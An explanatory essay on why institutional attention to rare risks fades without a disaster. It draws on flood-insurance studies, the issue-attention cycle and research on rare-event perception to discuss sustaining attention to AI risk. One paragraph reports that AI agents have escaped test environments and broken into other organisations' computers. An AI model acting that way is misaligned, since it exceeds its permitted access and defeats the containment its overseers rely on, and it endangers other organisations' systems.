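# Keeping institutions attentive to AI risk when no disaster has occurred

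## What does it take to keep attention on a risk that has not yet caused a disaster?

People and institutions tend to prepare for a hazard after it has hurt them, then let the preparations lapse as the memory fades. Households buy flood insurance after a flood and drop it a few years later. Governments fund epidemic control during an epidemic and reduce the funding when it ends. Economists, psychologists and historians have studied this habit for decades, mostly in natural disasters and industrial accidents. It now matters for artificial intelligence, because many researchers and some AI company leaders think the most capable systems could do enormous harm, yet no AI system has caused a catastrophe. If none does for years, legislatures, regulators and AI companies will have to keep paying for protection against something they have never seen happen.

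The history of safety regulation is not encouraging, because major safety laws have often followed disasters. Demos' *Good Rules*, a think tank's account of American regulation, traces some of the country's first occupational safety laws to a 1911 fire at the Triangle shirt factory in New York that killed 146 workers. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and two years later Congress created a federal aviation agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, cites the drug and airline cases as examples of industries that came under outside oversight only after people had died. This pattern is familiar to scholars of regulation,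 and *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, calls it a commonplace.

Lists like this one make the theory look stronger than it is, though. They start from a law and look back for the disaster, so they omit disasters that changed nothing and laws that needed no disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 as a partial exception, because the aviation industry itself backed it. Some of the triggers were not accidents. For example, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meatpackers, helped the food and drug law of 1906 pass. A country can also sometimes legislate in response to a disaster elsewhere. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mainly in Europe and Australia.

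With AI, waiting for a disaster before acting might fail outright. In a 2026 essay, *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Nathan Gardels relays a conversation that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had with the chief executive of an AI company. The executive expected no effective government intervention before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considered that the best case because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. This is second-hand testimony from an unnamed person, so it is better evidence of a mood in the industry than of what governments will do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in a 2002 analysis, *Existential Risks*, that trial and error cannot work for a risk that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, since nobody would be left in a position to apply the lesson.

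Some people dispute that AI belongs in this class. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes, without endorsing, the argument that most AI failures so far have been visible and repeated, so people can learn from them as they go. Both views could be right, because engineers may learn a great deal from small failures and still have no second chance after the largest one.

### What counts as attention

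*Institutional attention* here means the money, staff, enforced rules and leaders' time that an institution commits to a risk. Stated concern does not count, so a minister who calls flooding a national priority but leaves the flood agency's budget unchanged has given flooding no extra attention.

Budgets, staff numbers, inspections and policies in force are the obvious measures of attention, but each can mislead, so it is safer to look at several together. The political scientists Peters and Hogwood warned against relying on budgets alone (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985), because spending often changes without a new decision, for instance when more people qualify for an existing benefit. They preferred to count the organisations that a government creates, replaces or abolishes, since each of those steps takes a deliberate decision. But a reorganisation can leave the work unchanged,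 and work can change without a reorganisation. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, changed its approach to the environment considerably with hardly any change in its structure. Inspections can also become perfunctory, and rules can go unenforced.

Polls and headlines are weaker measures because they require nothing of the institution. They also depend heavily on what else is going on. For decades the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and war and the economy crowd out nearly everything else. A review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, covered some ten years of polling and found that pollution had largely vanished from answers to such questions while support for environmental protection held up. The first result alone would have suggested that Americans had stopped caring. Headlines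 favour whatever is new, so coverage of a hazard may well fall just as an agency finishes hiring its inspectors.

Polls give some indication of what governments will do. Peters and Hogwood compared answers to Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 with organisational change in twelve areas of US federal policy. Public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade in seven areas, and activity peaked in the following decade in four. The government moved first only in social welfare. This is consistent with officials responding to the public, but the data are grouped by decade, so a lag of one year can look the same as a lag of ten.

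### Disasters, warnings and quiet periods

A *precedent-setting disaster* is a catastrophe so harmful, and whose cause is so clear, that lawmakers and practitioners base their rules on preventing a repeat. One example is the 1942 fire at Boston's Cocoanut Grove nightclub. The fire killed 492 people in a packed building where possible exits were sealed or opened inwards and the main entrance was a revolving door, according to OHS Online's *Safety Timeline* (2007). Major changes to fire codes followed, including emergency lighting and posted occupancy limits.

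A *warning shot* is an event that shows a danger is real but does far less harm than the danger could. The SARS outbreak of 2002–03 killed fewer than 800 people and showed that a new coronavirus could spread between continents through air travel. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last line of defence. In 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and climbed away seconds before it would have hit them. A near miss can serve as a warning shot, but only if people hear about it and take it as a sign of danger, and they may just as easily take it as proof that the defences work.

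A *quiet period* is a time when a hazard causes no serious harm, whatever the underlying risk. For example, the Cascadia fault, off the Pacific coast of North America, last produced a great earthquake in January 1700, but strain has been building along it since. *Attention decay* is the decline of institutional attention or private precautions during a quiet period, as when a family stops replacing the water in its earthquake kit.

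The *half-life* of a surge in attention is the time it takes to lose half its size above the earlier level. Suppose an agency with 100 inspectors hires 80 more after a dam failure. The half-life is the time until the total falls to 140. If the decline is exponential, the number of inspectors after *t* years is

100 + 80 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of five years, the agency has 140 inspectors after five years and 120 after ten. Real agencies seldom shrink so smoothly; a single budget vote can remove the whole surge in an afternoon. Now suppose that a statute protects 50 of the 80 new posts. The total can never fall below 150, so it never reaches 140, and the surge has no half-life at all. A good deal turns on how much of a surge somebody manages to lock in while people still care.

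### Sustaining attention and creating it

Sustaining attention to a risk after a disaster and creating it when no disaster has happened should be treated as separate problems, but writers on the subject often merge them.

After a disaster, people trying to sustain attention can draw on survivors and bereaved families, an official inquiry, probably a statute, and an agency whose staff depend on it for their jobs. Their task is to slow the loss of attention. People trying to create attention before any disaster have none of this support and must persuade an institution to spend money on a harm that exists only in arguments and models. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) blames the neglect of rare catastrophes partly on an "unavailability heuristic", meaning that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and here there are none. He also notes that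 the public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, while experts are more worried than the public about rare catastrophes. A legislator who sides with the experts on these catastrophes therefore has few voters pushing in the same direction. Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, makes the best case for acting in advance.

Without a past disaster to mark at least one point where the threshold lay, it is also harder to know where the danger begins. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players are uncertain where the catastrophic threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

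Most of the evidence concerns sustaining attention after a disaster, because researchers can date a flood and count insurance policies before and after it. A disaster that has not occurred offers no comparable starting point, so anyone who applies this evidence to creating attention needs to justify doing so. Some of it seems to carry over, since a year without harm gives a budget committee the same weak reason to keep paying whether the last disaster was twenty years ago or never happened. The numbers carry over much less well, because a half-life measures how quickly a surge of attention fades and doesn't help predict whether one will occur. It is also unclear whether they would overstate or understate how long attention lasts without a disaster. Commitments based on analysis might fade faster than those based on experience, because no memory sustains them, or more slowly, because they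 never depended on fear.

As of December 2026, companies have disclosed many incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments or broke into other organisations' computers, but there has been no precedent-setting disaster. Most of the incidents exposed no personal data, and Fischer and Presta (2026) judged in *AI Goes Off Script* that none had clearly met the definition of a "critical safety incident" in US state laws. Attention to these incidents can fade like any other, and AI governance has no founding disaster to draw on if it does. Mengesha argues that AI governance must build its capacity to coordinate before the shocks that usually lead to the creation of such institutions.

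### Downs's issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) is the classic description of how public interest rises and falls. The economist Anthony Downs wrote it during a surge of American concern about the environment and wanted to know how long that concern would last. He proposed that public attention moves through a cycle of five stages.

In Downs's pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has barely noticed. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when everyone was talking about them. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, startle the public, and politicians promise that the country can solve the problem fairly soon. In the third stage, people gradually realise that a solution would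 require both money and sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the current situation, such as drivers whose cars cause smog. In the fourth stage, interest declines, almost imperceptibly at first. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time, a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with only brief returns of interest.

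Downs thought only some problems followed this course, most likely those that hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting drama. His examples, including poverty, racism and bad public transport, kept harming people after the public lost interest. A hazard in a quiet period has no steady supply of victims who might bring it back to public attention, so the cycle, if it applies at all, may understate how completely such a risk can disappear from public discussion.

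Downs says little about what outlasts the public's interest. He wrote that new institutions and programmes "almost always persist", and that problems that have been through the cycle go on receiving more effort than those that have not. But he does not ask what these institutions and programmes do or how they survive. Peters and Hogwood noticed that he was also vague about timing. The surge of interest may leave nothing behind if the public discovers the cost before the government acts, but if the discovery comes afterwards, laws and agencies already exist and they remain when people lose interest.

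To see what happens next, they coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell but usually stayed above its old level, and in five areas it was on average 66 per cent higher than before the peak. Much of the later activity involved replacing existing bodies. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s, as officials reworked what the New Deal had set up in a hurry.

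The 66 per cent figure should be treated with some caution because the periods in the data differ in length (the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982). After correcting for this, welfare rose from roughly one organisational change a year before its peak in the 1960s to two a year afterwards, but transportation, another of the five areas, fell from about 2.2 to 1.8. A count of changes also doesn't measure protection, since abolishing an agency counts as a change too. Downs's own example of a survivor was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the headquarters of the War on Poverty. Congress replaced it with a successor in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981, though some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continue in other departments. Finally, a record of federal organisations leaves out any danger for which the federal government never set one up.

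## How quickly do people drop their precautions after a flood?

Flood insurance gives a closer view of how attention decays than counts of federal agencies do. Standard US home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners who want cover must buy a separate policy and decide each year whether to renew it. Nearly all buy from the National Flood Insurance Program, which the federal government set up in 1968. Its records show how many policies each community held each year, and presidential disaster declarations show when and where large floods struck.

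*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) combines these two sets of records for 1990 to 2007. It covers 643 floods and 2,704 counties, which are home to 93 per cent of the population. A disaster declaration applies to a whole county, even if parts of it stay dry, so Gallagher counted a community as flooded only if the government had paid to repair public property there.

He could use take-up as a measure of belief because an owner faced almost the same price the year after a flood as the year before it. The programme set rates nationally for about ten types of flood zone and did not raise them for a house or a town that had just flooded. Between 1996 and 2005, rates rose by only 0.6 per cent a year after inflation for newer buildings and 1.5 per cent for older ones. Anyone who bought only after a flood had presumably come to think another one more likely.

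Gallagher estimated the effect with an event study, a method that lines up all the floods by date and tracks what happened before and after. In simplified form, his equation for a community in a given year is

log(take-up) = community effect + state-and-year effect + effect of a flood *τ* years ago + error

The community effect controls for permanent features of a place, such as how much of it lies on low ground, and the state-and-year effect controls for anything that affected the whole state at once, such as a recession. The remaining difference is the effect of the flood, provided that chance decides which communities flood in a particular year.

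Take-up of flood insurance was flat in the years before a flood. It rose 8 per cent above that level in the year of the flood and peaked at 9 per cent above it the year after, so a town with 1,000 policies before the flood would have had about 1,090 at the peak. Take-up then declined steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its earlier level. The half-life of the surge must therefore be shorter than nine years, and if the decline was roughly even, half of the extra policies had gone about four years after the peak. A second flood in the same community set off the same rise and fall, and less costly floods had as much effect as more costly ones.

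Some people bought insurance even though their own communities had not flooded. American television markets are large (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles, from Iowa almost to Canada), so a flood in one part makes the local news for many people far away. In unflooded communities that shared a market with a flooded one, take-up rose by about 3 per cent, a third of the response in the flooded places, and stayed up for six years. Within the market, distance from the flood made no difference. Nor did it matter whether the flooded county had a flood history like the viewers' own, which suggests that they were reacting to the news itself more than to anything it implied about their own risk of flooding. Social media may have a similar but weaker effect. In *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take‐Up*, Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues (2026) found a modest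 link between flood-related Twitter posts and insurance purchases from 2014 to 2018, which varied a good deal between counties.

### What a perfect record-keeper would do

A rise in insurance after a flood can be perfectly sensible, since a flood is evidence about how often floods happen. To find out whether the pattern fitted sensible learning, Gallagher compared it with the behaviour of an imaginary owner who remembers every flood on record and gives each year equal weight. That owner's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

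(*S* + *a*) / (*t* + *a* + *b*)

where *S* is the number of floods in *t* years of records, and *a* and *b* stand for what the owner believed at the start. Suppose that two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, and ignore the starting beliefs. If one of them floods in year 51, its estimate becomes 6/51, or 11.8 per cent, and the dry town's becomes 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. After nine more dry years in both places the estimates are 10 and 8.3 per cent. The gap has shrunk only from 2 points to 1.7, so the flooded town should still have most of its extra insurance. In the real data the extra insurance had gone by then.

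When Gallagher ran this model on the history of county floods since 1958, it predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. Versions that gave less weight to older floods fitted better.

That doesn't prove that individuals forget, because people who saw the flood may move away and newcomers may count only the floods since they arrived. Gallagher tested a model of this kind in which people move between counties at the average American rate and nobody forgets anything. Under many starting assumptions, he could not reject it. His direct evidence on migration is mixed. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, as one would expect if newcomers were the cause, but counties with many arrivals did not differ significantly from counties with few.

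### Why the estimates run from three years to nine

Later researchers have mostly found shorter effects. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2017) covers hurricanes and tropical storms in the Atlantic and Gulf states. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) covers only places where insurance is voluntary. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) follows New York City after Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, and separates the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent, from the streets just outside it.

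| Study | Setting | Largest rise in policies | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Flooded US communities, 1990–2007 | 9% | 9 years |
| Kousky | Atlantic and Gulf states, 2001–2010 | 7.2% | Gone by 3 years |
| Choi and colleagues | US areas where cover is voluntary | 7% | Gone after 5 years |
| Petkov and Ortega | New York flood zone | About 45% | 3 years |
| Petkov and Ortega | Up to 250 metres outside the zone | About 85% | Still there after 9 years, when the data end |

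Some of this spread may be statistical, because such studies treat the effect as over once it is too small to detect, and a larger sample can detect it for longer. Choi and colleagues found that the effect faded sooner in inland states than in Gulf and Atlantic coast states. They also found that a flood raised take-up much more if there had been one the year before.

A bigger problem, Kousky found, is that many of the buyers had no choice. People in high-risk areas who accept federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance and keep it. Excluding the policies required by the aid rules, purchases rose only 1.5 per cent after a hurricane, about a fifth of the total rise. This weakens Gallagher's case for treating take-up as a measure of belief, because floods changed who had to buy insurance even though they didn't change prices. The case still has some support, since the aid rules can't explain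 why people bought insurance after seeing floods elsewhere on television.

Before Hurricane Sandy, New York neighbourhoods mostly inside the flood zone had about 76 policies for every 100 buildings, and those mostly in the 250-metre strip just outside it had about 26. The storm flooded 87 per cent of houses in the zone and 32 per cent in the strip. Inside the zone, the number of policies surged in 2013 but was back to its old level by the fourth year after the storm. Between half and 70 per cent of the surge consisted of cheap group policies, which the government provided to aid recipients who had to stay insured for three years. When these ran out, owners could stay covered only by buying ordinary policies at much higher prices, and most let their cover lapse. The surge therefore lasted three years largely because of a federal rule, and it is weak evidence of how long New Yorkers remembered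 the storm.

Owners outside the flood zone didn't have to buy insurance, yet the increase there lasted until at least 2021. Petkov and Ortega attribute this to surprise. Many of these owners had probably thought they were safe until the flood. But they could also buy a policy for around $400 a year that was available only outside the zone, and they faced no sudden price rise in the third year. Surprise and price could both have helped sustain the increase, and evidence from one storm in one city can't separate their effects. The finding does show that precautions don't always fade within a few years, and it suggests that people may remember a lesson when it is new to them and acting on it remains inexpensive.

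*The representative heuristic and catastrophe-related risk behaviors* (Volkman-Wise, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) examined home insurance in Florida before and after the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. It used about a million policies from 2002 to 2008, issued by a state-backed insurer of high-risk properties, according to Melancon's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters*. The larger an owner's loss, the lower the deductible (the part of any damage that the owner must pay) they chose at the next renewal. In the calm years that followed, owners tended to reduce their cover. A count of policies would not show this, because a household that raises its deductible is still insured. The data stop three years after the last of the big hurricanes, so they cannot show how far cover eventually fell.

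Newer American figures will be harder to interpret, because owners who cancel their flood insurance now may be unable to pay for it. Since 2021 the flood programme has priced each property separately, and many owners' premiums have risen by up to 18 per cent a year. Enrolment has fallen from a peak of 5.7 million policies in 2009 to under 4.7 million, according to Carrier Management (2025). The decline began long before the new prices.

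### How long people keep a policy

Take-up counts everyone insured at a given moment, so it doesn't show the high turnover among policyholders. In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) used the programme's entire portfolio for 2001 to 2009 to track each new policy until it lapsed. The median policy lasted between two and four years.

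Their longest record covers the 841,000 policies that began in 2001. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of remaining policies that lapsed each year.

| Years since purchase | Still in force | Lapsed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 27% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 32% |
| 3 | 39% | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 29% | 12% |
| 6 | 25% | 14% |
| 7 | 22% | 12% |
| 8 | 19.6% | 11% |

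The lapse rate was 27 per cent in the first year, then averaged about 23 per cent a year through the fourth year and about 12 per cent a year through the eighth. The high rate in the second year probably reflects something that happened around 2002 and 2003, because people who first bought in 2002 dropped a third of their policies over roughly the same months, and no later group had a higher lapse rate in its second year than in its first. Lapses may have slowed overall because careless buyers left early and careful ones made up more and more of those who remained, even if nobody grew more committed.

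Moving house could also explain the lapses, because a policy ends when its owner moves. If the next owner insures the house, the programme counts that as a new policy. In a yearly government survey, an average of 15.6 per cent of Americans had lived somewhere else a year earlier. If policyholders moved at that rate, moves would account for a little over half of the lapses in the first year and could account for all of them from the fourth year on. The true share is probably smaller, because the survey includes tenants, who move more often than owners. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also point out that the median American had lived in the same home for five or six years, well beyond the median life of a policy. That comparison is rough, because a survey of current residents is more likely to include people who stay in one home for a long time. Still, moves cannot explain all of the heavy losses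 in the first two years.

Counting policies in force on a single date gives a more reassuring picture for the same reason. Resources' *Who holds on to their flood insurance* reports that close to 30 per cent of the policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. The share was 41 per cent in coastal zones exposed to storm surge and about 23 per cent outside mapped floodplains. Many owners in the high-risk zones have mortgages that require insurance, which may help explain why more of them keep their policies. Yet when Michel-Kerjan and colleagues followed new policies from the start, they found no significant difference between high-risk areas and the rest. They suggest that banks ask for proof of insurance when they issue a mortgage and may never check again.

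In the year after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the number of flood insurance policies rose by 14.3 per cent, at least three times the usual growth. Of the roughly 1.3 million policies that began in 2006, 48 per cent were still in force three years later, compared with 53 to 57 per cent for those that began in the previous three years. People who bought after the worst flood in the programme's history were, if anything, slightly quicker to leave. Owners who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than those who made none, but owners with very large claims dropped theirs sooner, perhaps because the flood had made the house unliveable or because they thought another one unlikely so soon.

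Even so, the total number of policies grew in most years, because new ones made up about a fifth of those in force. A population can keep up a precaution for years while most of its members give it up, as long as enough newcomers replace them.

### Seven floods and 1,293 settlements

Insurance records cover a few decades, but Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for the same pattern over nine centuries by studying where people in the Czech lands founded towns and villages. They picked seven extreme floods on the river Vltava, from 1118 to 1845, and dated 1,293 settlements from written records and archaeology. They measured how high each settlement stood above the normal level of the nearest watercourse, and compared the heights of settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in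 the first and second 25 years after it.

One study found that people built on higher ground in the generation after a flood. The next generation moved back down to about the old level, with no further significant change in the third or fourth. The researchers conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and that chronicles did little to change where people built.

"One generation" is a coarse measurement, though, because the researchers sorted settlements into 25-year blocks. Caution that faded after 15 years could look much the same as caution that lasted the full 25. The comparison with the rest of the country is also a problem, because heights rose there after the floods too, and by more than in the Vltava basin. The researchers plausibly reply that many of these floods hit much of Central Europe, but that leaves them without an unflooded region for comparison. Their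 other measure, the share of new settlements inside modern flood zones, was available for only 252 places and showed no significant overall difference between the years before and after a flood.

Fanta and colleagues give several reasons why people might return to the river even if they remembered the flood. People needed water every day, and early industry needed it too, whereas an extreme flood came once in several generations, so a founder who knew the danger could still reasonably choose the riverbank. As the population grew, especially after 1655, safe land ran short and people had to settle in riskier places. Property rights and political decisions also limited where anyone could build. Some of the founding dates may also be wrong. Land shortage explains well why a growing share of new settlements were in flood zones over the later centuries. It explains less well why people first moved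 uphill after a flood and then came down again, unless higher ground filled up within a generation each time.

Moving uphill had one advantage over insurance: nobody had to renew it. A village that the first generation founded on high ground was still there when the next generation built by the water, whereas an owner who skips one premium loses all cover.

Memory may also last longer where floods are common. Italy has had about 40 major floods since 2000. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025), a study of the Italian housing market, argues that households there judge which areas are dangerous from the historical memory of major floods, and that a single new flood may do little to change their minds. Longer memory in Italy would be compatible with the Czech result, since Fanta and colleagues think a warning survives if something repeats it about once a generation.

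## Why do precautions fade, and when is the fading a mistake?

A homeowner who cancels flood insurance after ten dry years may have forgotten the last flood, or may have sensibly concluded that floods are rarer than they seemed. The insurance records look the same in both cases, so telling a mistake from good judgement requires a standard for how much a dry year should lower the homeowner's estimate of the risk.

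### Two ways of learning from a flood

Imagine two owners in a town that has had two floods in 50 years. One uses the full record, like Gallagher's imaginary owner, and puts the yearly chance of a flood at 2/50, or 4 per cent. When the town floods again the next year, her estimate rises to 3/51, or 5.9 per cent. After nine more dry years, it falls to 3/60, or 5 per cent.

The other owner discounts the past. Each year he keeps 85 per cent of his previous estimate and bases the remaining 15 per cent on what has just happened:

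*p*(*t*) = 0.85 *p*(*t*−1) + 0.15 *x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is 1 in a year with a flood and 0 in a year without one. He also starts at 4 per cent, but the flood raises his estimate to 18.4 per cent. Each year without a flood then multiplies the estimate by 0.85, so after nine such years it is 4.3 per cent, almost where it began.

To find the half-life of the flood's effect on him, compare him with someone who discounts in the same way but whose town stayed dry. The flood opens a gap of 15 percentage points between them, and each later dry year shrinks the gap by the same factor of 0.85. The gap has halved when 0.85^*h* = 1/2, so

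*h* = ln 2 / −ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3 years

The half-life is only about three years when measured against his fixed starting level of 4 per cent, because his estimate would have drifted down even without the flood. After nine dry years, 23 per cent of the gap remains for him, compared with 85 per cent for the owner who uses the full record.

The insurance buyers in Gallagher's data were much more like the discounter in their timing, since their extra policies were gone within nine years. The size of their response was different, because take-up rose by only 9 per cent while the discounter's estimate more than quadruples.

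Over a very long period, the discounter's estimates average the true frequency of floods, but he is nearly always too worried or not worried enough. If the true chance is 4 per cent a year, his estimate drops below that ten years after a flood and keeps falling until the next one. After 20 years without a flood, he puts the chance at 0.7 per cent.

### Why recent events count for more

One explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they remember examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mental shortcut *availability*, the term that Wiener's "unavailability heuristic" plays on. In a 1973 experiment, they played people recorded lists of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 people asked which sex was more common on the list, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names, which were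 easier to remember. Similarly, a recent flood is easy to recall, so it makes floods seem common, and as the memory weakens they seem rare again. The experiment took minutes, so it doesn't show how quickly this happens over years. Gallagher notes that availability fits his insurance data, but so do several models in which people learn from incomplete information.

Many people have never experienced a flood. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied how people treat rare events they know only from brief experience. They had 100 students in Israel choose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and could press them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing.

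One of the six pairs resembled insurance. Students could choose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Of those who had read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had learned from the buttons.

The main reason was that the students stopped sampling early. The median student drew about seven times from each gamble, and a 10 per cent event fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time. Across the six pairs, 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the insurance-like pair, all 12 students who saw it less often than its odds implied gambled, but only six of the other 13 did. Students also relied more on their later draws. The second half of their samples predicted 75 per cent of their choices, and the first half only 59 per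 cent.

In 2006 the psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected that such students might be weighing the outcomes they saw fairly but had seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that this sampling error does not fully explain the neglect of rare events. Showing people a longer record should solve the problem if small samples are the only cause, but if people also underweight what they have seen, some of the neglect will remain.

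Precautions against a rare disaster could fade mostly because each person's experience is a small sample, even without any psychological bias. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in 30 years is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. If a large group of officials each spend a 30-year career in a different district, about three-quarters of them will retire without seeing the event. The rest will have seen it at least once and may think it more common than it is. The average of their experience is right, but a committee that decides by majority vote will probably side with those who have never seen it.

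Hertwig and colleagues suggest that a similar difference divides doctors from parents over vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a common childhood vaccine, whereas few doctors have seen such a case. The same difference may also help explain Wiener's observation that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, since most experts know these dangers from calculations and written records rather than experience.

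### People who are paid to look

Even people whose job is to look for a danger are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, roughly as an airport screener searches an X-ray of a bag. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent of the images did, they missed 30 per cent.

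People seem to miss more targets as the targets become even rarer. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that screening misses around 20 or 30 per cent of breast cancers, and suggests that radiologists miss about half of these because cancers are rare among the images they read.

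Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. But when Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having them search in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only remedy that helped was an occasional short period in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, and it also produced more false alarms. Airports that plant fake threats in luggage use a similar idea. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering.

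These tasks take seconds, so the results apply most directly to inspectors, screeners and people who watch for alarms, and less to ministers deciding budgets. But they show a decline in attention that would not appear in budgets or staff numbers. An agency can keep every post filled and every inspection on schedule while its inspectors miss a growing share of what they are looking for.

### How a town forgets when nobody does

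Gallagher's other possible explanation for the fall in insurance was that people move away. He put average migration between American counties at 5.5 per cent a year. If departures are random, 60 per cent of the people who lived through a flood are still there nine years later, so migration is too slow to explain why all the extra insurance had gone by then.

But migration also means that many residents have only a short record to learn from. Suppose a woman moved to the town four years before the flood and counts only the years she has lived there. Just after the flood, she has seen one flood in five years, which suggests a yearly chance of 20 per cent. After nine more dry years, she has seen one flood in 14 years, which suggests 7 per cent. Her estimate jumps and falls much as the discounter's does, though she remembers every year and weighs them all equally. So a model in which nobody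 forgets can also produce the rise and fall in the insurance data.

A reminder may work on someone whose memory of a disaster is fading, but a newcomer has nothing to be reminded of and needs a record of what happened. Institutions also gain newcomers as staff leave. If a tenth of an agency's staff leave each year at random, only about a third of those who handled a disaster will still be there a decade later.

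### How much a quiet year should count

David Eckles, who worked on the study of Florida hurricane insurance, thinks homeowners lower their estimate of the risk after each year without a loss. In Melancon's article, he objects that the true probability hasn't changed. But owners don't know the true probability, and a quiet year is slight evidence that it is low.

How much evidence depends on what they knew before. Suppose that disasters strike at random, at a constant yearly rate that nobody knows. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is and whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The starting belief is worth about as much as *b* years of records containing *a* disasters, so the starting estimate is *a*/*b*. If the true rate is *λ*, the chance of *T* quiet years in a row is e^(−*λT*).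 Multiplying the starting curve by this gives another gamma distribution, with *b* + *T* in place of *b*. After *T* quiet years, the estimate is therefore

*a* / (*b* + *T*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, the estimate starts at 2.0 per cent a year, and ten quiet years justify lowering it to 1.7 per cent. The discounting owner's estimate would have fallen from 2.0 to 0.4 per cent over the same period.

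But how far concern should fall also depends on the evidence behind the starting estimate, because the same 2 per cent can rest on strong evidence or on almost none.

| What the starting belief is worth | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years of records (*a* = 0.1) | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 50 years of records (*a* = 1) | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 500 years of records (*a* = 10) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

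The top row describes someone who thinks the hazard is probably negligible but might be severe. A few quiet years should greatly reassure this person, since a severe hazard would probably have struck by now. So a steep fall in concern can be reasonable when the original fear was little more than a guess. Such a fall is much harder to defend for American floods, for which there are decades of records.

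Even a justified fall in the estimate may not be large enough to justify dropping the precaution. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million a year to maintain and would prevent $100 million of damage in a flood. It is worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of a flood is above 1 per cent. If someone starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 50, their estimate would take 50 quiet years to fall that far.

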